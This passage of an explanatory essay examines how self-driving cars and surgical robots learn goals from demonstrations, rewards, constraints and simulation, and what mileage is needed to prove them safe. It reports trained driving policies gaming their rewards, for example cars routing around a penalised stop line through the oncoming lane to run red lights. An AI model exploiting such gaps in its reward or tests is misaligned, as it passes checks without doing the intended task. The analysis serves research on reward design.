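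Neural networks probably detected the pedestrians, but people at Tesla almost certainly decided that the car could roll through stop signs. The case therefore suggests that written rules don't always make a car obey the law, but it also shows their advantage, because the regulator, NHTSA, could see exactly what the function did. Tesla decided to disable the function ten days after first discussing it with the agency, and did so with a software update.

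The learned version of the habit appeared the following year. *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023) describes a livestream in which Musk said the new software had no line of code for stop signs. At one stop sign, the car slowed down but rolled over the painted marking. Elluswamy, who was also in the car, said Tesla's data showed only 0.5% of people coming to a full stop. A network that copied them faithfully would roll through 199 of every 200 stop signs. According to Musk, Tesla specially trained the system to stop because regulators insisted. One rolling stop is not enough to estimate how often the software did this, but the special training would have been unnecessary if the demonstrations had contained the right goal.

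Demonstrations do convey many good habits. Tesla reports in *Article 39*, its case for approval in Europe, that its supervised system passed 99.7% of tests at pedestrian crossings and 99.9% of tests of yielding to cyclists, on fixed routes in six cities. Tesla ran these tests itself, and someone had to define what counted as a pass.

The same document contains a request for an exemption that would let the car sometimes exceed the detected speed limit to keep up with traffic. Tesla examined 708 European samples in which the car was over the limit, and found that in 98% of the high-speed cases it drove no faster than the median of the vehicles around it. This shows that the system follows local custom, but a regulator may want it to follow the sign. In October 2026 NHTSA opened a review of a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the limits in active school zones (*ODI Resume*, 2026).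 The agency has not determined whether the allegation is true. Recordings of driving show only what drivers do, so no quantity of them can settle whether the car should follow custom or the law in a school zone.

### What a crash costs in points

Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by scoring what the car does instead of comparing it with a human. The designers then have to put a price on everything that matters. Suppose a manoeuvre, such as pulling out into a gap, earns 10 points and carries a 0.5% chance of a crash, which the reward scores at −1,000. Its expected value is

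10 − 0.005 × 1,000 = +5

so a policy that maximises reward will pull out. It breaks even at a crash probability of 1%. If the designers raise the penalty to 10,000, this manoeuvre comes out at −40 and the car waits. But the break-even point has only moved to 0.1%, and a manoeuvre with a 0.05% chance of a crash is again worth +5. A fleet that made it a million times would crash about 500 times.

A car must accept some risk to drive at all, but its designers may choose reward values that make it accept more risk than they realize. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, developed eight checks for such errors and applied them to 19 research papers, ten of them in detail. A reward that fails any of the first four checks is flawed, while failing any of the others is a warning.

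| Check | What to look for | Result for driving |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Points for how to drive, not for the outcome | In 13 of 19 papers |
| Order of preference | A worse trip scores higher than a better one | 7 of 9 rewards prefer crashing halfway to staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | The reward accepts more crashes than people would | All 9 accept more than a drunk teenager causes |
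| Loopholes | The policy earns points by behaving badly | None catastrophic; one car clung to the middle of the track |
| Missing attributes | Something people care about earns nothing | Example: passenger comfort |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms count the same harm | Example: collisions and repair costs |
| Trial-and-error design | Designers adjust the reward until training works | All 8 teams that described their process |
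| Incomplete description | Readers cannot reconstruct the task | 9 of 10 papers |

Reward shaping means giving extra reward for behaviour that usually helps, such as staying in lane, so that the policy learns faster. It fails in situations where that behaviour is wrong. For example, one paper used a penalty for changing lanes, which discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically.

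The risk check extends the calculation above to a whole trip. Suppose a 10-kilometre trip earns 10 points, staying parked earns 0, and crashing halfway loses 1,000. Driving and staying parked then score the same on average when there are 100 successful trips for every crash, or one crash every 1,005 kilometres. Any driver who crashes less often than that scores higher than a parked car. Knox and colleagues compared such break-even rates with a rough estimate of the crash rate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as those drivers would have scored higher than staying parked. One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply, but the other eight were meant for driving.

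Researchers set crash penalties low because an untrained policy that loses a million points for every crash may learn to stay parked, and then it never gets enough practice to improve. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. This seems right, but it requires designers to decide what the true value is, whereas the eight teams had adjusted their rewards until the policy behaved well.

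These papers are old and describe research systems, so they are weak evidence about the rewards companies use today, but the difficulty remains. *LaWanle* reports that two recent driving models, AutoVLA and Alpamayo-R1, train on rewards from rule-based scores, so people still decide what to reward. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive method for validating a driving reward. It describes some of Knox's checks as impractical to do by hand, because nobody can anticipate every behaviour a reward might encourage on a real road.

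### Penalties and constraints

Designers can also take a harm out of the score and put a limit on it:

penalty: maximise (reward − weight × harm)

constraint: maximise reward, provided that harm ≤ limit

If the chance of a crash is limited to 0.01% per manoeuvre, the car will not enter a gap with a 0.5% chance of a crash, whether the reward is 10 points or 10 million. Somebody still has to choose the limit, but no reward is large enough to override it. Ranked rules have the same property. However, a constraint in training is weaker than a runtime safety layer, because nothing blocks the action if the policy has learned the limit imperfectly.

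*A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Safety-Aware Haptic Shared Control in Surgical Robotics* (Zhang, Handwerker and Varga, 2026) compares the two approaches in a simulated task where a human and a robot push the same instrument tip along a straight path, steer it around an obstacle and return to the path. Two of the training methods subtract points for getting too close to the obstacle or touching it. The third trains on whichever is larger, the violation of the safety limit or the shortfall from a performance target. While the violation is larger, the policy gains nothing by finishing faster.

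The researchers trained policies on a sphere and tested them, without retraining, on a cube in a different position. The constrained policy never touched the cube, but it stayed within a centimetre of the planned path only 2.8% of the time. The more successful penalty-trained policy stayed that close 30.4% of the time, but overlapped the cube 1.1% of the time. The other penalty-trained policy also avoided the cube, but a policy can avoid collisions by not getting past the obstacle, and this one covered only 60% of the route on average.

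Two people then played the human's role, using a hand-held device connected to the simulation. The constrained policies completed all 20 of their trials without a collision. The penalty-trained policies completed 36 of 40, and three of the four overlapped the obstacle at some point. In the best set-up, the constrained policy was also slightly faster than the others.

The comparison is small, but it favours constraints for limits that a robot must not trade away. The two operators had also supplied the device's calibration data, and the obstacle they worked around was a rigid sphere. The training methods differed in more than their treatment of safety, and a heavier penalty might have narrowed the gap. On a more complicated obstacle, the constrained policy also made larger detours, typically 26 mm from the planned path, against 8 mm for the more successful penalty-trained policy. Inside a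 patient, a 26 mm detour could take the instrument into tissue that the constraint does not cover.

### Goals from preferences and language

People can often recognise good driving without being able to score it. Developers can therefore show them pairs of clips, ask which is better, and train a model to assign rewards R that reproduce the answers. In the usual formula,

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(R(B) − R(A)))

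so a lead of 2 points means that about 88% should prefer A. On Elluswamy's wet road, people could say whether they would go round the puddle, and nobody would need to set a weight for water. Chatbots are the best evidence that this works. Their developers trained them partly on such comparisons, and they follow requests to be polite or tactful that no programmer has defined.

Like imitation, the method has relied on false cues in robotics. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a study of three robot tasks in which the learned reward depended on the wrong features even after people had supplied many comparisons. If people always prefer the clips in which the car goes round the puddle, and the road is empty in all of those clips, the comparisons cannot show that the empty road was the reason.

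*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) offers some of the best evidence that a machine can learn a limit nobody has written down. Its motivating example is tailgating, which most drivers avoid without being able to define it. The method starts with a controller that can do the task but hasn't been given the limit, and compares where it goes with where the experts go. If the experts consistently avoid a region that the controller would cut through, the method treats that region as unsafe and trains a safety filter to keep the controller out of it. In four simulated tasks, including steering a simple car around an obstacle and keeping a drone off the ground, the filter did about as well as one trained with the correct safety labels.

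None of the four tasks involved tailgating. The researchers chose limits they could write down, which allowed them to check the answers. The method also assumes that experts leave the controller's route for safety. If they avoid a street because it is bumpy, the filter will treat the street as dangerous and be too cautious, which is usually better than being too bold.

Language is a more direct way to give a robot its goal, since a surgeon could ask it to be gentle near the bowel. Driving models that include a language model do perform better in closed-loop tests. But *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* points out that nobody yet knows whether these models reason about causes or have found new shortcuts in the language, because the standard driving scores cannot distinguish the two. In research on robot arms, models that combine vision, language and action are largely insensitive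 to changes in the wording of their instructions, according to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, possibly because the stream of images outweighs the few words. A surgical robot with the same problem might not learn the goal from a surgeon's request to be gentle.

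## How far trial and error can be used when mistakes cause harm

After designers choose a reward, a policy still has to learn by trial and error which actions earn it. Errors on a road or in an operating theatre can injure people, so researchers have developed several substitutes for real-world experience.

### Why a policy has to fail

Many reinforcement learning algorithms compare each outcome with a forecast:

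advantage = reward that followed the action − reward expected in that situation

A second network, the value network, forecasts the score, and the advantage is the actual score minus that forecast. If the advantage is positive, the algorithm makes the action more likely in similar situations, and if it is negative, less likely. Suppose the value network predicts 5 points at a junction, and the policy pulls out into a short gap and crashes, which loses 1,000 points. The advantage is −1,005, and the policy becomes much less likely to pull out in similar situations. If the policy had never tried so short a gap, the algorithm would have had no advantage to compute for that action. The policy could then avoid the crash only by generalising from something similar, such as a crash at another junction, and this may not work well if that crash was on a dry road and the new junction is icy.

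A policy can need tens of millions of kilometres of driving experience before it performs one manoeuvre reliably. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple (2025) trained a policy in simulation and tested it on a motorway where an obstruction forces several lanes to merge into one. After 100 million training steps, equivalent to about a year of non-stop driving, the cars still left their lanes and crashed. After a billion steps they avoided collisions, but only those on the right got through. After 10 billion, cars in the left lane sometimes merged. All the cars merged reliably only after 100 billion steps, or about 90 million kilometres.

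The policy was learning the rest of driving at the same time, so learning only to merge might take less driving. Even so, 90 million kilometres is roughly a quarter of the distance that Waymo reported for its driverless cars in August 2026, and an untrained policy would have crashed constantly at first. A simulator can reset the cars after each crash, which is impossible on a public road.

Surgery has the same problem. *Learning intraoperative organ manipulation with context-based reinforcement learning* estimates that a policy needs hundreds of thousands to millions of interactions. A robot cannot practice this way on patients, because even its first attempt could cut an artery and cause irreversible harm.

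### Learning from recordings

In offline reinforcement learning, developers attach rewards to recorded driving or surgery and train the policy on those records. The policy never acts during training, so training cannot hurt anyone. The policy can also learn to choose the better of two recorded actions, which plain imitation does not do.

The method assumes that the recordings include the alternative actions. If drivers approached a certain kind of gap 1,000 times and always waited, the network's estimate for pulling out is a guess. If the guess is too high, the policy will choose to pull out, and no recorded crash will correct it. *Imitation Is Not Enough*, a Waymo study (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022), notes that offline methods add an imitation term to counter such overestimates. The term makes the policy safer but also keeps it close to what people already did.

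Developers can also create artificial examples of failures that are missing from their data. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) found that 30 million examples of human driving were not enough to teach a Waymo network to handle complex situations. They altered the recorded paths so that the car hit something or left the road, and added penalties for those events. The resulting network drove a real car, but the method covers only the kinds of failure that the alterations produce.

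### Practising under limits or supervision

With a shield or a control barrier function, a robot can experiment on real tissue and learn from any movement that the safeguard permits. This approach assumes that engineers already know at what point a movement becomes harmful. For example, a robot can keep its distance from a vessel and still tear tissue by pulling too hard. The policy may also come to rely on the shield unless the designers penalise the commands that the shield blocks.

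A human supervisor can catch harms that nobody listed in advance. Cosmos' *Watch robot perform gallbladder surgery in pig* reports that a surgical robot responded to and learned from a surgical team's spoken commands in an experiment on gallbladders from pig cadavers. The robot's high-level network also issued corrective instructions to the network controlling its movements. The abstract in Neuroscience News' *Robot Achieves Complex Surgery Autonomously Through AI Training* reports success on all eight gallbladders without human intervention.

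Supervision works only if the supervisor has time to react. An instrument 5 mm from a vessel and moving toward it at 6 mm per second touches it in 0.83 seconds, before a surgeon can notice the problem and say so. Supervisors are therefore most useful for catching slow mistakes, such as working on the wrong side of an organ.

### Waymo's mixture of imitation and reward

A simulator allows fast mistakes as well. Lu and colleagues trained a driving policy there on recordings of more than 100,000 miles in San Francisco, cut into 10-second segments. The policy maximised

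expected reward + λ × similarity to the human driver's actions

where λ sets the weight of imitation. The imitation term taught the policy to drive naturally, so the reward only had to cover safety. It subtracted points when the car came within a metre of another vehicle or of the road edge. At 40 centimetres from another vehicle, for example, the penalty was 0.6.

The researchers also trained a classifier to find segments in which an existing Waymo planner would probably crash or nearly crash. The table shows results for policies trained on the hardest 10% of segments. A failure is any collision or departure from the road.

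| Training method | Failures, hardest 1% of segments | Failures, all segments | Route covered, all segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of recordings | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Imitation in closed-loop simulation | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

On the hardest segments, the mixture of imitation and reinforcement learning failed 38% less often than the better imitation method. Across all segments combined, it did no better, and it covered less of the route. Some of the gain may therefore come from driving a shorter distance, although Lu and colleagues found that a small reward for progress restored much of the distance without a major loss of safety. Reinforcement learning alone produced swerving and abrupt acceleration. In one case the car slowed in a junction and another car hit it from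 behind.

The other vehicles in this simulator replayed their recorded movements and could not react. In a sample of 40 failures by the mixed policy, 15 were collisions in which a replayed vehicle drove into the car after the car left the recorded path. A real driver might have braked. Waymo now considers replay insufficient and simulates traffic that responds to the car, which requires a model of how other people drive.

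### Apple's 1.6 billion simulated kilometres

Self-play provides that model by having the policy control every road user. *TerraZero* (2026) calls this an automatic curriculum because the surrounding traffic becomes more competent as the policy improves.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues used eight synthetic maps with 136 kilometres of road, which they stretched and flipped for variety. Up to 150 cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians shared each simulated world, all controlled by one network of six million parameters. Each received rewards for reaching its destination and keeping to its lane, and penalties for collisions, harsh movements and running red lights or stop signs. The researchers varied the weights of these rewards and penalties, so some drivers were cautious, others ran red lights, and a few drove against the traffic. A car could not see the others' weights, so it had to respond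 to whatever they did.

A full training run covered 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving, or 9,500 years, in under ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors. At the reported price of under $5 per million kilometres, the run cost less than $8,000. Training used no recordings of human driving.

The researchers then tested the system without further training on three benchmarks: CARLA, which uses scripted hazards, and nuPlan and Waymax, which are based on recorded traffic. It beat all previous systems on each benchmark, including those built for it. In Waymax it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. The researchers judged that only five were avoidable and its fault, and attributed the rest to other vehicles' unrealistic behaviour or to scenarios that began with a collision. In nuPlan it had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenarios, none of which they considered its fault.

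This is strong evidence that trial and error can teach the decisions involved in driving. It is little evidence about whether trial and error can teach a car to see, because the simulator gave the policy the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles with only simple noise. The policy's safety record in simulation is not comparable to that of human drivers, because the simulated traffic consisted of copies of the policy, all set to put safety first. The policy drove more than 3 million kilometres between incidents in those conditions, while American drivers average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash.

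Later studies differ on how much self-play itself contributes. In *DriveZero* (2026), self-play did about as well as training a single car among recorded and rule-based traffic. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), a policy trained by self-play served as the DAgger expert, correcting a camera-based learner in situations the learner had reached. On a test with realistic images, the learner scored 3.1 points higher than one trained with a single car and 14.6 points higher than one that only copied the expert.

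In self-play, copies of one policy can also settle on driving habits that people do not share. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that such drivers may be unable to coordinate safely with humans, and adds a reward based on a model of human driving. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) also adds some human driving data. PlusAI's *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes using self-play to train autonomous trucks for rare combinations of events, though the company has a commercial interest in the method.

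### Learned world models

Developers can train a world model, like the one Tesla uses as a simulator, on ordinary video. This is useful in surgery, where recordings rarely include the robot's exact movements. In *Surgical WAM*, Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) say that existing datasets with these movements contain hundreds to a few thousand demonstrations. They trained a network first to predict surgical video, and then to predict video and robot movements together. This raised its average success on four simulated tasks from 63.5% to 77.8%, with the same number of labelled demonstrations.

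The gain came from better imitation, not from trial and error inside the model. For a policy to learn by trial and error there, the model would have to predict the results of the policy's mistakes correctly, and surgical videos mostly show competent surgeons. A model trained on few examples of torn vessels may predict that a vessel will hold when it would actually tear.

The evidence on driving has a similar gap. Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Sim2Real-AD* that work on world models had improved training and testing but had not shown that policies trained by reinforcement learning in simulation could be deployed directly on real vehicles.

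### From the simulator to a real machine

Two 2026 studies transferred policies trained in conventional simulators to real machines. Huang and colleagues put one, with no training on real driving, in a full-size Ford van, which followed a car, avoided obstacles and handled a stop sign. They divide the gap between simulation and reality into differences in what the machine observes and differences in how it responds to commands.

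*MILER* (Steinecker, Trescher and colleagues, 2026) addressed both differences and tested its policy over a longer distance. Its simulator gives the policy an overhead map of its surroundings rather than realistic images. The map marks each area as drivable (road or gravel), semi-drivable (grass), non-drivable or unknown. Training took a billion steps over more than two million episodes, which ran in about 68 hours on one graphics processor. On the real vehicle, another network turns camera and lidar data into the same kind of map.

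The policy drives a virtual car in the simulator, and a conventional controller makes the real vehicle follow that car. Without this arrangement, the vehicle failed to take the first curve of the test track and stopped in front of an obstacle. With it, two vehicles weighing 1.8 and 2.5 tonnes covered a combined 17.3 kilometres, at up to 33.6 km/h, without human intervention. They drove past trees and barriers, around hairpin bends and through tall grass. On the last lap, in rain and fading light, one vehicle stopped at a gap it had passed through before, because its perception system now made the gap look too narrow.

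The result shows that a policy can learn to steer around obstacles while crashing only in simulation. The track had no moving vehicles, so the policy was not tested in traffic, and the distance was far too short to estimate how often it would crash.

The Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK, 2025) reported that a surgical robot trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator had retracted tissue, picked up gauze and clipped a blood vessel in a live animal. The announcement gives no success rates. MedTech Spectrum's *Cornerstone Robotics completes world's first clinical validation of autonomous surgery* identifies the animal as one pig weighing about 30 kg, so the test was not clinical in the usual sense of involving human patients.

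*SimRetract* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between simulation and reality more carefully. The robot in the study takes over a retractor, an instrument that holds a wound open, from a surgeon's hand. Its policy learned in simulation by imitating a scripted expert, but moving such a policy to a real robot raises the same problem as moving one learned by trial and error. Two surgeons defined 50 positions on an artificial abdomen, and the researchers tested each version of the policy at all of them.

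| Version | Grasped, simulation | Grasped, real robot | Wound held open, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 94% | 90% | 78% |
| No blanked-out inputs in training | 96% | 88% | 68% |
| No practice at recovering from errors | 80% | 78% | 34% |
| No smoothing of movements | 86% | 54% | 42% |
| Background left visible | 88% | 22% | 12% |

The full system hides everything in the camera image except the retractor. Leaving the background visible made little difference in simulation but ruined the real robot's performance. A developer who chose the version with the highest score in simulation would also have missed the one that performed best on the real robot.

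### How an optimiser exploits a simulator's errors

A high simulated score can come from good behaviour or from a fault in the simulator:

simulated score = real performance + simulator error

Suppose one policy would score 90 in reality and gains 1 point from errors in the simulator, while another would score 70 and gains 25. The algorithm selects the second, because it scores 95 in simulation and the first scores 91. Training tries millions of variations, so it tends to find whatever errors raise the score.

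Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, ran into several problems while trying to reproduce Apple's approach for Tartu, Estonia. Their early cars took sharp bends faster than real tyres would allow, because the simulator did not limit grip. After the researchers added friction, a car that entered a bend too fast ran wide.

The training simulator penalised a car for crossing a red stop line, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction. Some cars ran red lights without a penalty by going around the line in the oncoming lane. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations that the researchers inspected in CARLA. Most of the others involved cars that had crossed the line but not fully entered the junction when the light changed, which CARLA penalises but the training simulator did not.

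A common defence is to vary the simulator's settings, so that tricks relying on one exact setting stop working. Sisask and colleagues randomly made steering and acceleration up to 10% stronger or weaker. Without this variation, their policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA, where cars respond to commands differently than in the training simulator. Variation helps with quantities that engineers know are uncertain, but it would not have closed the gap beside the stop line, because every version of the simulator had that gap.

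### Why tissue is harder to simulate than traffic

Driving simulators reproduce road layouts, the movement of rigid vehicles and the timing of a merge fairly well, but they do worse with rain on a sensor or a driver's reaction to something unusual. They can often end an episode at a collision without calculating how the metal bends, because a good drive involves no contact with other objects. An operation consists largely of contact, so a surgical simulator has to predict how an organ stretches, slips, tears and bleeds when an instrument touches it.

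*Contact-Stable Deformable Tissue Simulation Using Implicit Integration and Live-Pose Grasp Constraints* (Oh, Yee et al., 2026) shows how difficult it is to simulate even grasping. The researchers built simulated organs from recordings of animal tissue, dividing each organ into thousands of small elements. Two standard methods of calculating the elements' motion failed on the first frame. A third was stable, but when the simulated jaws gripped a rabbit's appendix by friction, it slipped out in all 15 trials. The researchers therefore added a rule that attaches the tissue to the jaws when they close. The appendix then stayed in the jaws in 13 of 15 trials, but the model could no longer represent slipping or tearing, which are among the mistakes a surgical policy most needs to learn from.

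A camera also cannot see everything that determines how an organ moves. When Oh and colleagues simulated five of a surgeon's lifts, points on the appendix ended up about 11.8 mm from where they should have been. Simply assuming that the nearby tissue moved rigidly with the instrument gave an error of 5.9 mm. Making the simulated tissue 32 times stiffer barely changed the result, so the researchers suspect hidden attachments behind the organ. They use the simulator to screen policies before tests on real equipment, and do not claim that it is biologically accurate. Adding 1,009 simulated episodes to the training data did not improve the real robot's performance.

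This simulator's slowness also limits trial and error. Its faster version runs at about a ninth of real-time speed, so a million one-minute attempts would take about 17 years on one graphics processor. By contrast, Apple's driving simulator ran 360,000 times faster than real time on eight processors.

Bleeding is hard to simulate because its source and flow depend on what the robot has just cut, and the blood covers tissue the robot needs to see. *CRESSim-Neo* (2026) can model tissue changing as heat seals it, and represents blood as particles that a simulated suction tool can remove. This is enough to practise suction, but a realistic haemorrhage would also require the right vessels, pressure and clotting. Smoke from a heated instrument drifts, scatters light and clears at a rate that depends on ventilation, so the simulator has to reproduce both its movement and its appearance.

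These difficulties have affected real robots. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* calls the mismatch between simulated and real tissue a primary cause of failure, and cites an early tissue-handling policy that succeeded about half the time after transfer from simulation. *Adaptive Control of the Redundant Axis of a Surgical Robot* describes a robot that learned to cut simulated tissue but sometimes became entangled in the real material or deformed it.

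### What people still have to write

Advocates of learning can point out that Apple's policy learned zip merging and turning around at a blocked road from a short list of rewards and a great deal of practice, though the researchers never wrote a rule for either. The list was much easier to write than a rulebook covering every situation.

But some unrewarded behaviour did not emerge reliably. Sisask and colleagues penalised collisions in general but did not specifically reward yielding to pedestrians. In 64 tests with someone waiting at a crossing, their car stopped in 39%. When the person was already walking, it drove across in front of them in 15% of tests and usually passed behind them in the rest. A car can avoid hitting pedestrians without giving way to them. The researchers suggest adding a penalty for failing to stop for waiting pedestrians, but they have not found a general way to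 calculate whether a car has yielded at a stop line. People who design rewards therefore face the same difficulty with vague legal terms as people who write explicit rules.

Designers of surgical simulators make similar decisions. In *SurgicAI* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a suturing robot succeeds at placing a needle if the tip is within 5 mm of the entry point and within 10 degrees of the correct angle. These thresholds are adjustable, but training does not push a policy to be more precise than its score requires. Steinecker and colleagues likewise specified how slowly their vehicle should drive on grass.

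Even established driving benchmarks define good driving differently. According to Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, CARLA penalises running a red light nearly as much as hitting another vehicle, while nuPlan does not penalise it at all. Waymo uses an AI system, the Waymo Critic, to detect bad driving in simulation and on the road. The system may detect faults that are hard to write as formulas, but Waymo still had to tune it to recognise the behaviour it wanted to catch.

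Mistakes in these specifications are at least easy to find. The Tartu team watched recordings and saw its simulated cars dodging the stop line, so it can change the penalty before the policy drives a real vehicle. Watching recordings will not reveal a fault that the simulator leaves out. Waymo, which has a commercial interest in emphasising its driverless mileage, argues that driving without a human supervisor reveals situations that simulation and supervised driving can hide.

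## Rare cases and how much data they demand

If some faults appear only on real roads, a company has to drive a long way to find them. It has to drive much further to show that the dangerous ones are rare, because fatal crashes are rare even among human drivers. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, of Mobileye, argue that end-to-end systems require far more driving than modular ones.

### Proof by mileage

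In a study for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. The American rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Call the probability of a death in any one mile F. If every mile carries the same risk, the probability of driving n miles without a death is (1 − F)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, a car that only just matches human drivers should have no more than a 5% chance of such a clean record:

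(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3.0 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars averaging 25 miles per hour day and night would take about 12.5 years to drive that far. If one person died during the test, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles. Other claims need different distances:

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
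| No worse than human drivers, if the test has no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% better than human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row gives the distance a car that really is 20% better must drive to have an 80% chance of passing the test. Waymo reported more than 200 million driverless miles in August 2026, which is enough for useful comparisons of injuries and crashes but not of deaths. The national average is also a rough benchmark for a robotaxi that drives only in certain cities. Outsiders may not know other companies' mileage. According to Carrier Management (2026), American companies have to report their crashes but not the miles they drive, and Waymo discloses its driverless mileage voluntarily.

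The calculation assumes that the risk per mile stays constant, and a major software change undermines that assumption. Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and the company replaces its driving network after a year. The first 208 million miles were then driven by a system that is no longer on the road. They are still some evidence about the new system if engineers can show that little else has changed, but Kalra and Paddock point out that verifying a change in performance takes many millions of miles. A modular design helps if engineers can change one module and leave the rest alone. Retraining a jointly trained system can alter its behaviour anywhere, whether or not it has modules.

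The same arithmetic applies to surgery. If surgeons would accept one fatal error in 10,000 operations, a robot would have to complete about 30,000 operations without one to show that it meets that standard. The robot that operated on pig gallbladders succeeded on all eight, which shows with the same confidence only that its failure rate is below about 31%.

### The 2016 argument for dividing the system

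Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua started their 2016 paper from a similar limit. To tell whether a system fails in a share ε of situations or in twice that share, engineers need on the order of 1/ε examples. Even at the higher rate, they would expect only one failure in 1/(2ε) examples, so with far fewer they would probably see none at either rate. If the acceptable rate is one in a billion, validation therefore takes about a billion examples. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua add that training the system is likely to take several orders of magnitude more.

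Their proposed way round this limit is to test the parts separately. A module that prevents collisions with other vehicles fails when a vehicle is in a dangerous position and the detector misses it:

P(failure) = P(dangerous position) × P(missed, given a dangerous position)

Engineers would have to wait a long time to measure the last term directly. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume it is no larger than the detector's miss rate for vehicles in general. Vehicles in dangerous positions are close and easy to see, and unusual types are more likely to be at the roadside than directly ahead. Under this assumption, engineers can measure the general miss rate instead, using every vehicle in every image.

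A separate radar detector adds another small factor to the product. If an accident requires T components to fail together, and each is at most c times as likely to fail when the earlier ones have failed, then

P(all fail) ≤ cᵀ × P₁ × P₂ × … × P_T

If three components each fail once in a million and c = 1.1, the result is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. By the paper's formula, engineers could support this figure with about 16 million examples in which no component failed, while testing the combined system directly would take about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ examples.

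The saving comes from redundancy more than from modularity. The three components have to do the same job, such as detecting the vehicle ahead, so that the car crashes only if all three miss it. Perception, prediction and planning do different jobs, and a failure in any one of them can cause a crash. If each of these stages fails once in a million, together they fail about three times in a million. An end-to-end driver could also gain from redundancy if a runtime safety layer with its own sensors checked it.

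The calculation also has a leftover term, the probability that the whole system fails even though every module works. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give a burst tyre as an example and assume the probability is close to zero. But the term also covers every danger the engineers did not think of, such as a fallen load that no detector can recognise. Testing the modules separately cannot measure this probability, so the 1/ε limit still applies to this part of the risk.

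### When components fail together

The figure of 10⁻¹⁸ depends heavily on c, because shared blind spots weaken redundancy here just as they do in a safety layer. Suppose two components each fail once in a million, and the second fails in a tenth of the cases where the first does. Both then fail in

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁷

of cases, and not in 10⁻¹². In this example c is 100,000. The second component has made the system 10 times safer, when the engineers expected it to be a million times safer.

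Checking that the two components fail almost independently takes as much data as testing them separately was meant to save. To show that the second component fails only about once in a million even when the first has failed, engineers would have to observe about 3 million failures of the first. At one failure per million examples, that takes about 3 trillion examples, roughly what they would need to test the joint failure rate directly.

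The independence assumption therefore needs support from outside the road data. Some comes from physics, because darkness and glare affect a camera but not a radar. Engineers can also find conditions in which one sensor fails and test the other there. This takes much less driving, but it covers only the causes of failure engineers know about.

### The 2026 argument about the tail

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) moved the argument from testing to training in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, a May post on Mobileye's website. They start from two features of driving. Most driving is routine, and the difficult situations form a long tail of cases that are each very rare. Many scenes also have several acceptable actions, but a recording shows only the one the driver took.

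Suppose half of all drivers pass a traffic island on the left and half on the right, and both are legal. A network that has correctly learned to assign each side a 50% probability still receives a correction after every example, towards the side that driver chose. The corrections average out to zero, but in any finite training run they do not cancel exactly, and the remainder disturbs the parameters the network needs for rare cases.

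To see how much this matters, let a rare case make up a share p of the training examples, and let T be the number of examples. The rare case pushes the relevant parameter the same way each time, so its total effect, the signal, grows in proportion to pT. The leftover corrections behave like steps taken at random to the left or right, so their total grows only as √T. They also spread across the d dimensions of the problem, which leaves √(T/d) in any one direction. Hence

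signal / noise = pT / √(T/d) = p√(Td)

The network learns the case reliably only if this ratio is at least about 1, which requires

T ≥ 1 / (d p²)

If d is 10,000, a case that makes up one in a million examples requires about 100 million examples, of which 100 show the case. A case ten times rarer requires about 10 billion, of which 1,000 show it, so the network must be trained on ten times as many examples of the rarer case to learn it.

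Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua then assume that the frequencies of the cases follow Zipf's law, under which the case ranked i has a frequency proportional to 1/i^β. A smaller β means a heavier tail, with more of the total probability in very rare cases. If the network has learned every case down to some rank and none below it, its error ε is the combined frequency of the cases below. The data requirement becomes

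T ≥ 1 / (d × ε^(2β/(β−1)))

At β = 2 the power of ε is 4, so halving the error takes 2⁴ = 16 times as much data. At β = 1.25 the power is 10, so it takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as much. Under the classical rate, halving the error takes twice as much.

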